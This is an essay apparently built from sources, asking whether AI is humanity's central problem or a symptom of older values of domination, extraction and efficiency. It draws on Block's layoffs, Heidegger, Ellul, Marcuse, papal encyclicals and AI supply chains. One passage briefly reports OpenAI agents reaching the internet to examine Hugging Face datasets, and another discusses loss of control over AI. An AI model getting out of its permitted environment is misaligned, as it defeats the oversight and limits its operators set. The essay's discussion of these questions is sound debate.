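# Is AI the central issue for humanity, or a symptom of domination, extraction and the pursuit of efficiency?

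## What does it mean to call AI the central issue, or a symptom?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has become the subject of an argument about what is wrong with the world and where to start fixing it. Some thinkers hold that AI is the most important problem humanity faces, because its capabilities create dangers that no earlier technology did. Others see AI as the latest expression of much older habits of ruling over other people, taking their labour and resources, and treating efficiency as the measure of everything. They think changing what a civilisation values matters more than governing any one machine. Economists, philosophers, AI researchers and popes have all taken part in the argument, and they often misunderstand each other, partly because "central" and "symptom" each have several meanings.

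### One company, two descriptions

In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, said he was laying off more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. He told shareholders that a much smaller team using AI tools "can do more and do it better". Block had just posted a 24% rise in quarterly gross profit, and its shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next morning, as Kurtenbach reported in *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (2026).

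For someone who thinks AI is the central issue, this case is a direct example. A growing company decided that software could replace two-fifths of its staff, and investors welcomed the decision.

A critic of Block's values would say the company used AI as a new excuse for familiar cost-cutting. *Jack Dorsey's 4,000 job cuts at Block arouse suspicions of AI-washing* (The Star, 2026) reports that Block had more than tripled its workforce between 2019 and 2022, and that its share price had fallen roughly 40% since the start of 2025. Dorsey admitted to over-hiring. He also set a target of more than $2 million in gross profit per employee, four times the pre-pandemic level. Aaron Zamost, who once ran Block's communications, noted that the cuts had shrunk the policy team and eliminated diversity roles, and in remarks reprinted by the technology site Gizmodo he called this ordinary cost management.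 Language models do not seem to explain the elimination of diversity roles.

Later events have not settled the question. By August, Dorsey was saying that Block shipped products faster with nearly half the staff gone, as Adams reported in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (2026). Adjusted operating income then rose 92% in the third quarter, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributed nearly all of the increase to consumer lending, so it is poor evidence either way about whether AI can do the work of 4,000 people. Both descriptions could also be true, if an owner is using a really new tool to pursue the same aims as before.

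### The terms of the dispute

Most of the systems in this argument are large language models. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to give answers that people or automatic graders score highly. The models write, summarise, translate and program. An AI agent is a model that can use software tools to carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Block's finance chief expects agents to appear on company organisation charts alongside human teams, according to Rogelberg's *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (2026).

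Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or society intend, which is separate from how clever the system is. People disagree about when the term applies. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had developed got onto the internet to examine datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An alignment researcher would want to know why the agents tried this. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) objects that talk of rogue agents presented a company's security failure as a quirk of the machine.

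Domination is power that the people subject to it cannot effectively check or contest. The philosopher Philip Pettit wrote that one person dominates another to the extent that he has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. On this definition, which *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes in order to dispute, a master who happens to be gentle still dominates his slave, because he has the capacity to interfere. Slavery is the clearest case, but domination comes in degrees. Philosophers disagree about who or what can dominate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018), and that bears on whether a market or an AI system could do it, or only the people behind them.

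Extraction is taking labour, data or natural resources from others while returning little of the value and leaving them with the expense and harm. A company whose data centre used a great deal of power and water would not be extracting anything in this sense if it paid a fair price for them and cleaned up its pollution.

Efficiency means getting more of a measured output from a given input. Dorsey's target is an example. If about 6,000 people remained at Block, its third-quarter gross profit of $3.23 billion works out to a little over $2 million per employee a year, so the company has roughly met the target. Critics object to using efficiency as the final standard of worth, though hardly anyone objects to efficiency itself. Their concern is that gross profit per employee doesn't measure what happened to the other 4,000 people.

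Organising values are the goals and standards by which a society's institutions decide what to build, reward and discard. They can differ from the values people profess. Heather Zorn, an Amazon vice president, gave a frank example when she explained how the company judges its staff's use of AI. Amazon tracks adoption, engagement and time saved, but "the ultimate KPI [key performance indicator] is revenue growth", as Rogelberg reported. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, argued in an interview with the Carnegie Council that technology reflects deliberate decisions about what people build and who benefits.

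*Rocks, Water, Words*, an essay from the University of California Humanities Research Institute (UCHRI), says that AI enhances "neocolonial extractive techniques" and makes social domination maximally efficient. Even this critique therefore implies that AI has some causal effect of its own.

### Four senses of "central"

Calling AI the central issue may mean that it is the main cause of humanity's other problems. Almost nobody can fully believe this, because war, poverty and pollution are older than computers.

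It may mean instead that more could be lost, or gained, through AI than through anything else. That can be true even if AI has done little damage so far. People living below a cracked dam would be right to worry about it more than their leaking roofs, even though it hasn't flooded anyone yet. Expert rankings of global risks are relevant to this sense of the claim, but not to the question of causes.

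A campaigner or donor who calls AI the central issue usually means a third thing, that AI is the best place to act. That depends on how large the problem is, whether anyone can do anything about it, how many people are already trying, and how long the chance to act will last, so even an enormous problem may not be the best one to work on now.

Finally, AI may be the question that most defines the age, as industrialisation was for much of the nineteenth century. This is a judgement about meaning, so AI could define the age even if it turned out to be safe.

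A person can consistently believe that profit-seeking causes most of AI's harms, that AI still carries the largest stakes, and that competition law is the best place to act. Much of the heated argument comes from people mistaking a claim about causes, stakes or where to act for a claim about one of the others.

The senses also call for different kinds of evidence, and there is some data on where people disagree. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down arguments about AI risk made by guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, those that would remain if the two speakers agreed on everything else. On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes, 26% concerned forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. On jobs, nearly half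 concerned forecasts and about 7% concerned values.

So the dispute looks less moral than it sounds, at least on that podcast. The show leans towards scientific and technological argument, and its guests were debating whether AI is dangerous, a narrower question than what underlies the danger. A debate between a theologian and an economist would probably reveal more conflict over values. One of the pairs already hints at such a conflict. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will concentrate and whether the disruption will correct itself, and evidence could help to answer both questions. But they also disagree about something no forecast can settle, which is what a society owes the people who lose from a change that is good on average.

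### What "symptom" claims

In medicine, a symptom is a sign of an underlying disease. People who call AI a symptom usually make three claims: that AI's harms have a deeper cause, that the same harms would arise in another way without AI, and that treating AI alone is futile. It is easy to move from the first claim to the third without noticing that the third doesn't follow from the first alone.

A symptom can need treatment in its own right. When a fever caused by an infection climbs dangerously, a doctor brings it down while an antibiotic treats the infection. A bacterium causes cholera, but patients die of dehydration, and replacing the lost fluid saves most of them even though it has no effect on the bacterium.

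Even if the harm would return, acting against it is not necessarily futile. A Chinese worker surnamed Zhou checked the output of language models until language models took over that job too. His employer offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. In April 2026 a Hangzhou court published its ruling that the dismissal was unlawful, because replacing a worker with AI was not the kind of "major change" in circumstances that lets a company end a contract, as *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports. Even if employers under the same pressure find another way to shed staff next year, Zhou still has his claim to extra compensation, and people suffer less overall if the harm returns later or on a smaller scale.

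In the fullest recent statement of the symptom view, Luccioni and LaCroix argue that public alarm makes a scapegoat of AI and draws attention away from energy use, labour exploitation and concentrated corporate power. They call this error "symptomatic reductionism", which means reading a structural problem through its most visible sign. They also argue that any policy meant to govern "AI" must fail, because the term names no single class of technology. Yet they recommend new, targeted laws, and they cite with approval a British one against AI models that generate child sexual abuse material. Their argument against general policy is therefore an objection to vague drafting, which would hold even if AI had no deeper cause and would not apply to a law that defined its object well.

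The metaphor also misleads because a symptom such as a rash does not usually make the disease worse, whereas AI may strengthen whatever produced it. An essay from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues that the move to giant data centres has increased their owners' lobbying power so much that they can press governments and power companies to revive defunct coal plants. If that is right, restraining AI is one way to address its causes.

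### The two arguments

The symptom thesis, in premises, runs roughly like this:

1. Institutions build and use technology according to their organising values.
2. The values now in charge reward profit, control and measured output, and give little weight to the people who bear the costs.
3. Those values produced domination and extraction long before AI, with whatever tools were to hand.
4. If AI vanished and the values stayed, similar harms would come by other means.
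5. So AI's harms come mainly from the values, and changing the values matters more than governing AI.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4. The second half of the conclusion also assumes that people can change a civilisation's values in time to matter. The list omits this premise, and someone could accept the whole diagnosis but still doubt it.

The distinctive-risk thesis goes as follows:

1. AI systems are gaining capabilities that no earlier tool had, such as making plans and carrying them out unsupervised.
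2. Nobody can yet reliably make such systems pursue what their designers intend.
3. Some of the resulting failures would leave no chance to try again.
4. Better values would not remove the danger, since well-meaning developers make mistakes and a single reckless one may be enough.
5. So these capabilities need rules of their own under almost any social values.

Many people who don't object to capitalism reject this argument. In Koçak and colleagues' comparison, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, answers that capabilities will arrive gradually and countermeasures with them, much as spam filters followed spam. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how the technology behaves.

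The two theses are compatible. Most of AI's harms could come from old values, while a few of its dangers, perhaps the worst, come from its capabilities. The theses compete for priority because money, political attention and time are limited.

### Two tests

A reader can try both theses on any particular harm with a pair of thought experiments.

One test is to imagine the same institutions with the same goals but without AI, and ask who would still be hurt, how badly and how soon. Job cuts largely fit the symptom thesis. Elon Musk cut 80% of Twitter's staff before today's AI agents existed. According to the *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), an outplacement firm's monthly count, American employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Companies attributed 28% of November's cuts to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs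 highest in years, report says*, 2026). Even if those companies were all telling the truth, most of that month's cuts had other reasons.

But 28% still matters, and it can be hard to work out what would have happened without AI. The Star cites a survey of executives in which nearly all the layoffs blamed on AI were made in anticipation of savings that had not yet arrived. Without AI, companies would lose that pretext, but they would still be eager to cut jobs before checking whether the savings were real. Zhou's case is even harder to imagine without AI, because his job was supervising language models and would not have existed.

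Loss of control over an AI system is a much clearer case, because it cannot happen without AI. A defender of the symptom thesis can reply that the same competitive pressures would produce some other catastrophe. Perhaps they would, but that catastrophe would have different odds, and the claim that it would happen needs a separate argument.

The other test is to imagine AI with the same capabilities but better values, in institutions that reward different things. The Chinese rulings roughly approximate this because they leave the technology in use but change who pays for it. In an earlier case, a Beijing arbitration panel found that a company had adopted AI voluntarily, to stay competitive, and could not shift the risks of that choice onto its staff. Displacement under such a rule is much less harmful, which again favours the symptom thesis. But ordinary contract law achieved this without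 a change of values across a civilisation, in a country whose authorities are also trying to keep up in a global AI race, as Swezey notes in *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds* (2026).

Concentrated power is harder to fix with better values. Suppose a well-meaning company or government had AI so capable that no court, union or electorate could stop it. McCammon argues in *Re[Public]an Reasons* (2015) that there is a kind of power nobody should hold over anyone else, even if they use it only for good. Republican philosophers call it domination. By that standard, good intentions are not enough. The better values would have to include outside checks on whoever runs the systems, and those checks would include rules about AI.

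Even a society of saints could lose control of AI, because they could still build a machine that pursued something other than what they meant. It is fair to reply that their values would lead them to wait until they knew how to build it safely. But waiting changes which systems exist, and the test was to hold those fixed. It is also much the same restraint that advocates of AI rules are asking for now.

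## Why have philosophers and popes located the problem in values and not in machines?

The symptom thesis long predates language models. In the mid-twentieth century, several European philosophers argued that people misunderstand technology when they picture it as a collection of machines. On this view, people must come to see a river as a supply of power before they dam it for electricity, and the trouble starts with that change in how they see it. Popes have since made a related argument in terms of Catholic social teaching, and Leo XIV applied it to AI in May 2026.

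### The river as a power supply

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger gave the most famous version of this argument in a 1953 lecture, *The Question Concerning Technology*. He starts from the everyday view that technology is a means to an end and something humans do, and he grants that this is correct, even of a jet aircraft. But people who stop there assume that their only task is to handle the tool properly, and he thinks that treating technology as neutral blinds them to what it is.

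Heidegger goes back to the Greeks to find what underlies the everyday view. He takes the example of a silver chalice made for a religious rite. On his reading of Aristotle, the silver, the shape, the rite and the smith all shared responsibility for the chalice, whereas we would say that the smith caused it. Making meant bringing something hidden into view, which is why Heidegger calls technology "a way of revealing". In other words, people who make things in a certain way also come to see the world in a certain way.

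Heidegger argues that modern technology treats nature as something that must yield energy for people to extract and stockpile. An old windmill turns when the wind blows, but it doesn't store the wind's energy. Coal is mined from the land to give heat, the heat makes steam, and the steam runs a factory, with every step directed towards "the maximum yield at the minimum expense". His best example is the Rhine. A wooden bridge joined its banks for hundreds of years without changing what the river was, but a hydroelectric plant makes the river part of the plant, a "water power supplier". Even the Rhine that people enjoy as landscape, he says, is now an object on call for tour groups sent by the holiday industry.

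Heidegger calls things seen in this way "standing-reserve", a stock that counts only because it is ready for further use. He calls the way of seeing itself "enframing" and insists that it is "nothing on the order of a machine". Later in the lecture, he argues that people become part of the stock too. He points to the phrase "human resources" as evidence and describes a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather but now works for the paper industry, whether he knows it or not. Block's target for gross profit per employee would be another example of treating people as stock.

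But Heidegger is an awkward ally for anyone who wants to change a civilisation's values. He distrusted the very word "value", because he thought that to value a thing is already to rate it by its worth to somebody. He also did not think that people had chosen enframing. According to *The Question Concerning Technology*, modern technology is "no merely human doing". A scientist who studies nature as an object of research, for example, has already taken on a way of seeing that he did not invent. If so, legislation could not undo it. In an interview published after his death, Heidegger said that only a god could save us, and many readers have called him a fatalist.

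Heidegger replies to this in the lecture, in a passage that Hyperlogos reproduces. He says it is always too late to step outside enframing and choose a relationship to it, but never too late to ask whether we experience ourselves as people whose activities it drives. For him, freedom begins with noticing this. That may well be true of a person, but it suggests very little that a legislature could do.

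### The trouble with a single essence

Heidegger, who had joined the Nazi party in 1933, gave an earlier version of the lecture in Bremen in 1949. In it he said that mechanised agriculture was "in essence the same" as the production of corpses in gas chambers. The later text keeps the line about agriculture as a "mechanized food industry" but drops the comparison. The comparison shows what can go wrong with his method. If the essence of technology is a way of seeing, and every modern machine shares that essence, then the theory leaves out the differences between a combine harvester and a death camp.

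Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology who studied under Herbert Marcuse, made this objection in *Questioning Technology* (1999) without going back to the idea that tools are neutral. He argues that several designs can usually do the same job, so efficiency alone can't determine the choice, and social demands settle it. Once those demands become part of the technical standards, the result looks purely technical.

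One of his examples is Minitel, a network of small home terminals that the French telephone service gave away in the 1980s so that people could look up information. Users found ways to message each other on the same terminals, and the information service became largely a place to chat and flirt. Heidegger's account doesn't allow for this change, which mattered greatly to the users. It has the same problem with AI, where similar mathematics can help a radiologist find a tumour or an army choose a target.

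The historian Lewis Mumford divided technology into two kinds. One centralises power and subordinates human life to industrial and economic demands. With the other, people try to fit technical development to moral values, human variety and the natural world. *Totalitarian Technics* (2025) applies this division to AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's notes. With this distinction, a hospital can at least ask who controls the recordings and whether the time saved is spent on patients or on fitting in more appointments.

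A follower of Heidegger would answer that sorting good machines from bad ones is the habit he was warning about. *The Ethical Significance of Gelassenheit in Martin Heidegger* (2026) applies his argument to AI. It accepts that biased and opaque systems are a problem, but argues that the deeper danger is that people come to approach the whole world through prediction and efficiency. It contrasts this "calculative" thinking with Heidegger's "meditative" thinking, which leaves room for reflection, care and meaning. *Gelassenheit*, roughly "releasement", was his word for using devices without letting them take over.

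The reply is partly convincing. Every AI tool in a hospital could be accurate and fair, yet nobody might sit with the dying because no tool records it. But somebody still has to decide which tools the hospital buys, and Feenberg is much more useful than Heidegger on that question.

### The one best method

Jacques Ellul, a French historian, sociologist and lay theologian, was more interested in what people do all day in offices, factories and ministries than in how the world appears to them. By "technique" he meant far more than machinery. *The Technological Society* describes a search for "the one best method" of achieving any result. Elwell's *Technique and Control* (2026) defines technique to include physical technologies, ways of organising people and the mindset behind them. So a propaganda campaign and an athlete's training plan are techniques, just as a lathe is.

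Ellul explained the spread of technique roughly as follows. People compare the available methods by some measurement, and one wins. Choosing any other method then looks irrational, so nobody really chooses. He called this automatism, and remarked that once a new surgical operation becomes possible, people no longer decide whether to perform it. Rivals must adopt the winning method or fall behind. The method then causes problems, such as traffic in a fast-growing city, and people look to further techniques to solve them. Means accumulate, and people stop asking what they were for. *Totalitarian Technics* sums this up as "a self-perpetuating system of means detached from ends".

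Machine learning is close to a pure case of the pursuit of efficiency. A developer picks a score, and a program adjusts billions of numbers to improve it.

Ellul also thought that one civilisation, ancient Greece, had held technique back. The Greeks had a coherent science, he writes, yet they made "a conscious effort" to economise on means, because they saw science as part of wisdom and a conception of life. If he was right, values can restrain technique. But he probably overstated the contrast. Whoever built the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek bronze calculator with dozens of gears, clearly applied a good deal of astronomy.

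Ellul was much gloomier about modern societies. The editor of the papers from a 1962 conference on technology in California wrote that we must put technology "in the control of reason". Ellul did not attend but sent a long essay doubting that this was still possible, and the participants argued over the essay, as The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* recounts.

Ellul's theory is perhaps the easiest of these to test, since it implies that groups who refuse the most efficient method should shrink or fail. The Old Order Amish of North America are one such group. Each congregation decides which devices fit its common life, and many Amish keep the telephone in a shed outside because a phone in the kitchen would replace visiting. Their population has still roughly doubled every twenty years.

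Ellul's defenders can say that the Amish rely on other people's hospitals and other people's army, and that a state facing armed rivals isn't free to refuse technology as they do. I think this is a fair point about states, though it makes competition the explanation rather than technique itself. But if every successful refusal is a special case, nothing could count against the theory. Ellul answered the charge of fatalism in the foreword to the American edition, where he said he was describing what would happen if people gave up their responsibilities. That leaves room for hope, but it also makes the theory even harder to test.

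The same difficulty is worse for Heidegger. His admirers say that he was offering an interpretation of modern life, and that it makes no more sense to test it than to test a reading of *Hamlet*. They may be right, but the symptom thesis includes a prediction that similar harms would come by other means if AI vanished, and an interpretation alone can't support that prediction.

### Nitrogen from the air

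One of Heidegger's examples of how industry challenges nature is that air is now "set upon to yield nitrogen". He doesn't say what the nitrogen is for. It goes largely into fertiliser, and by common estimates between two-fifths and a half of the people alive today eat food that depends on it. Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch, who made the process work, wanted exactly what Heidegger complains of, the greatest yield at the least expense. The same kind of effort spread surgery, vaccination and clean water. Someone who has just had a routine operation that would have killed her grandmother may be quite glad that nobody treated the operation as an object of choice.

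The defenders answer that Ellul never denied the benefits, but held that technical progress always has harmful effects that people can't separate from the good ones. The nitrogen process also supplied explosives for the First World War, and fertiliser washing off fields kills fish. These harms are real, but they don't show that billions of people would be better off without the process. Countries that spread fertiliser more carefully have also cut the pollution while still feeding their people.

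The second answer is stronger. Feeding people is a good reason to want more grain per acre, and that reason is separate from the measurement. The critics object to a society that has forgotten such reasons and wants more per acre, or per employee, just to raise the number. This version of the critique withstands the objection, but it is much more modest, because it only asks us to consider what the efficiency is for, and sometimes there will be an excellent reason.

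### From mastering nature to mastering people

Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, refugees from Germany, wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in California during the Second World War. They wanted to know why a civilisation that valued reason so highly had produced fascism, and part of their answer was that people had learned to dominate nature and one another by the same means.

The argument starts with early humans, who feared nature because they were at its mercy. They gained power over it by learning to treat particular things as interchangeable examples of a kind, which they could count, predict and use. This kind of reason is very good for finding means but can't show which ends are worth pursuing. To use it, people must also master themselves, by putting off pleasure and ignoring whatever doesn't serve the plan. Once they see everything as material, they have no reason to make an exception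 for other people, so whoever is strong enough can organise the rest like timber.

Their illustration comes from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his oarsmen's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. The ship gets past, but mastering the danger has required self-denial from Odysseus, who hears the song but can't move, and obedience from the men he commands, who row without hearing it.

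This is a memorable account of a mood, but it has an obvious gap as history, because people dominated each other thoroughly when they had very little mastery of nature. The Greeks, who Ellul says restrained their technique, kept slaves. Aristotle called the slave a living tool, and added that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would have no need of slaves. Horkheimer and Adorno could take the first remark as support, since Aristotle already regarded a man as equipment. The second remark supports the opposite view, that better machines might set people free.

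Herbert Marcuse, their colleague in exile, tried to keep both possibilities open. He had studied with Heidegger in Freiburg and wanted to make his teacher's idea political. *The origin of one-dimensionality* (Lotz, 2026) describes him as turning Heidegger's analysis of technology into a concept of social domination. Marcuse shifted the question from the fate of the West, which Heidegger had written about, to who held power.

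*One-Dimensional Man* (Marcuse, 1964) opens with the claim that "a comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom prevails" in advanced industrial societies. Marcuse thought the problem was that steps such as mechanising painful work and merging small firms into more productive corporations are reasonable. In his view, opposing a system seems mad when it provides the goods people want. People then lose the ability to imagine another arrangement, which is why he called their thinking one-dimensional. TheCollector's *Herbert Marcuse’s One-Dimensional Man* connects this to Horkheimer and Adorno's criticism of scientific and technological thought.

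He agrees that individual machines are politically neutral, since a computer can serve a capitalist or a socialist administration equally well. But he argues that once technology becomes the general form of production, it defines a whole culture in advance. Science treats nature as material to control and organise, and the resulting concepts can then be used to control and organise people. This approach has a political purpose before any minister or manager gives an instruction. Dividing a craft into forty timed movements, for example, determines who will understand the work and who will merely do it, whatever the factory's owner thinks about workers' rights.

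*Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (2026) uses the idea to explain how online labour platforms turn complicated skills into metrics, and how generative AI may press creative work into standard forms. It also notes Marcuse's more hopeful belief that people could redesign technology around other values and make it serve liberation.

### Similar machines under different flags

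If technology expresses a society's values, societies with different values ought to build different technology. The Soviet Union provided a rough test of this idea. Lenin thought the methods of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who had timed workers' movements with a stopwatch, were brutal, but in 1918 he urged the new Soviet state to study them. Although the revolution had abolished private ownership, the state still turned the Dnieper into a water power supplier, building a dam with advice from American engineers and its first turbines from an American company.

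Marcuse anticipated this and criticised both capitalist and state-socialist societies, as Philopedia's *One-Dimensional Man* notes, because both measured success by output and ran production from above. They professed different values but were organised around similar ones. I think this is a good answer to the charge that he was only complaining about capitalism.

But anyone who holds the symptom thesis has to explain why two societies with such different founding beliefs ended up with the same organising values. Perhaps the technology led them there, because a dam or a steel mill needs central control whoever owns it. In that case, technology shapes values as much as values shape technology, and regulating machines is also a way of changing values. Or perhaps the cause was military rivalry, and neither side could risk a gentler way of making steel. In that case, a country that changes its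 values alone will be under pressure to change them back. The critics' diagnosis could still be right under either explanation, but it would be less obvious that values should change first.

In 1968 Jürgen Habermas, a younger member of the same school, challenged Marcuse's occasional hope for a new science that would approach nature as a partner. He argued that under any social order, human work consists of controlling things to get results, and that nobody had an alternative science to offer. He thought the fault lay in applying reasoning aimed at control to matters people should settle by talking to one another.

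Feenberg takes a position between the two, keeping Marcuse's hope but asking for different designs instead of a different physics. On AI, the Boston Review (2024) asks what a more public-spirited and less military research agenda might have produced. This can't be tested, but one can look at who funded early AI research and what they wanted from it. American defence agencies funded much of it, so their interests probably influenced it.

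### Machine learning as calculation

In *Artificial intelligence, calculative reason, and technical domination* (2026), Niclas Rautenberg applies three of these philosophers' lines of thought to today's AI. He argues that machine learning, though it seems new, continues a "drive towards mathematization and control" that he traces to the ancient world. He quotes Kate Crawford, who studies AI's material impact, on Silicon Valley's aim to capture the planet in computer-readable form.

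Rautenberg begins with Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, and takes from him the idea that technology is a tool for mathematising the world. In the 1930s Husserl had traced this mathematising to Galileo. Geometry had grown out of surveyors' measurements of fields, but it described perfect lines and circles that no field contains. Galileo then treated nature as if it were made of such shapes. Even warmth and colour, which have no shape, could be expressed as numbers by measuring something that varies with them. The method was hugely successful, and people gradually mistook its results for reality and forgot the everyday world it had started from.

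A bank that uses a lending model repeats these steps on a small scale. It records an applicant's life as a row of numbers. A program finds which numbers went with repayment in the past and uses them to give her a score. Anything the bank didn't record, such as a brother who would certainly lend her the money in a bad month, has no effect on that score. By the end, the loan officer refers to her by her score, as "a 580".

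Rautenberg then draws on Heidegger to argue that AI is both an expression of a thirst for domination and a tool for it, and that human beings become stock for others to compute and exploit. This drive to dominate alienates the people who have it as well as those they control. But he thinks Husserl and Heidegger can't explain how AI is embedded in society, so he turns to Marcuse for the connection between calculating reason and capitalist production. He concludes that technology is always political and needs a political response, "even from academics".

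This order of argument repairs Heidegger's greatest weakness, because voters can oppose capitalists more easily than they can oppose enframing. But it still traces AI to a drive that goes back to antiquity, and that drive also lies behind tide tables, the census and double-entry bookkeeping. The drive can't by itself explain why some of these did great harm and others very little, or why AI arrived when it did. An old motive can also lead to something unfamiliar. Physicists had wanted to understand matter for centuries before that wish led to the atomic bomb, and the bomb still needed its own treaties.

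*The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) recommends something smaller and perhaps more attainable, which it calls "ontological literacy". This is the ability to recognise what worldview a tool puts into practice and when calculation is the wrong approach. Engineers usually say that training a neural network discovers patterns already in the data. On the paper's Heideggerian reading, training lays down a mathematical framework that determines beforehand what can appear as knowable at all. Making the model more accurate won't expose this framework, because accuracy is measured within it. In the lending example, a loan officer with ontological literacy would still use the score, but she might also ask about the brother.

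### What the popes added

Catholic teaching came to these questions through factory work, and from the start the Church asked for both moral change and factory laws. On 15 May 1891 Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on the condition of industrial workers. He called it shameful "to misuse men as though they were things in the pursuit of gain". He also defended private property, called for wages a worker could live on, backed workers' associations and told governments to step in when a class of people was suffering and nothing else would help.

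Pope Francis took up the philosophers' theme in *Laudato si'* (2015), his encyclical on the environment. He called the problem the "technocratic paradigm", which means letting efficiency, control and profit alone shape personal, social and economic decisions. He drew heavily on Romano Guardini, a priest and theologian who had written about technology and power around the same time as Heidegger. But Francis also expressed gratitude for progress in medicine and engineering, and said that nobody was suggesting a return to the Stone Age. Unlike Heidegger, he held that people are still free to limit and direct technology.

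Robert Prevost chose the name Leo in 2025 partly because he saw AI as another industrial revolution. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives the subject of his first encyclical as "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*.

Leo adopts Francis's concept of the technocratic paradigm in paragraphs 92 to 94 and argues in paragraph 104 that AI is not neutral. *Laudato si'* had already argued this about technology in general, because its products create a framework that shapes how people live and tends to follow the interests of powerful groups. With AI, the human choices behind the technology are easy to identify. Before a user types a question, other people have already influenced the reply by deciding which texts the model learns from, which answers earn a high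 score, and which jobs a company will give it.

Leo wants people to change, but in paragraph 106 he argues that law is needed too. In paragraph 107 he considers a remedy that AI companies find attractive, a "more moral AI", and argues that it is not enough if a few people choose the morality. This objection is central to the dispute about alignment. If a laboratory built a system that always followed the laboratory's principles, everybody else would live under principles they had no part in choosing and could not contest. Pettit would call that domination, even if the principles were kind.

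In paragraph 110 Leo speaks of "disarming" AI, a word he likes to use. In his first speech as pope he wished the world a peace that was "unarmed and disarming", and a few days later he asked journalists to disarm their words, though not to stop speaking. Applied to AI, the metaphor likewise suggests keeping the technology but ending its use as a weapon in contests for power. In paragraph 112 he returns to the philosophers' oldest complaint, that efficiency has become the ultimate measure. Because his objection is to making it the ultimate measure, he can still say that a clinic does good by seeing twice as many patients, as long as the clinic isn't finally judged by that number.

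A secular reader may wonder whose values should replace efficiency. Efficiency appeals partly because people who disagree about God, the family and the good life can still agree that a shorter queue is better than a longer one. Without it as a common measure, they may have to fight over the disagreements they were avoiding. Leo's objection to a morality chosen by a few could also apply to a Church in which a few men define doctrine.

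The best reply is that efficiency was never a neutral standard. Somebody still decides whose time the shorter queue should save, and whether to count the harm to the receptionist who lost her job. People already settle questions of value when they choose what to measure, so they might as well do it openly. The legal half of Leo's position also helps him here. Catholics can ask for laws that protect workers or keep a human responsible for a decision to kill, and they can give reasons based on human dignity that many unbelievers share. They then have to win the argument in a legislature, where other people can outvote them.

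## Does AI repeat older patterns of domination and extraction?

Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) follows the industry from mines to warehouses to military contracts. In the first chapter, she drives from Silicon Valley to a small mining community in Clayton Valley, Nevada, to see where the lithium in computers comes from. On her website, Crawford argues that technical systems look objective but "serve and intensify existing systems of power". She told MIT Technology Review (2021) that AI is neither artificial, since it comes from minerals and human labour, nor intelligent, since it is only statistical analysis at scale. The claim that AI is not intelligent looks much weaker now than it did in 2021, but her account of the supply chain doesn't depend on it.

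One way to check the account is to follow a single product, such as ChatGPT, and ask who gains and who loses at each stage.

### Mines, refineries and chip factories

Chatbots run on servers, which need copper, steel and small amounts of other materials that, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), include gallium, germanium, tantalum and tungsten. Some of the world's tantalum comes from eastern Congo, where armed groups have long made money from the mines. Intel needed more than four years to understand its suppliers well enough to keep Congolese tantalum out of its processors.

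Critics of the industry often mention the children who dig for cobalt in Congo, as Arun (2025) does in *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*. The children's situation is as bad as she says. But most cobalt and lithium goes into batteries, so phones and electric cars account for far more of this mining than chatbots do. This criticism applies more to the electronics industry as a whole than to AI.

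China has the most power at this stage. It is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the IEA tracks, with an average share of around 70%, according to Electric Energy Online (2026). When China restricted exports of rare earths in April 2025, some car factories abroad had to cut production or shut temporarily. Colonies that supplied raw materials to Europe rarely had that kind of power over their customers.

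The big profits come later in the supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the ones that run AI. Nvidia's gross profit is roughly 70% of its sales.

### Who owns the data centres

The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecasts a further 75% increase in 2026. Five of these companies together now invest more than the world invests in oil and gas production.

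*Artificial Power*, a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group that Crawford co-founded, treats this spending as the central issue. Around 2012 it became clear that existing methods worked much better with more data and computing power. The companies that already had plenty of both gained the most, hired the best researchers and steered the field towards even larger models. In 2023 newcomers seemed about to disrupt the market. In 2025 the institute counted six leading companies: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft was backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google were backing Anthropic.

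The list leaves out Chinese companies, some of which give away strong models that anyone can run. The report also called AI a bubble with no profitable use on the horizon. The IEA notes that the main providers have since reported tripling their active users and increasing their revenue fivefold within a year. This doesn't show that they are profitable, but if their products are good, the worry about who controls them becomes more serious.

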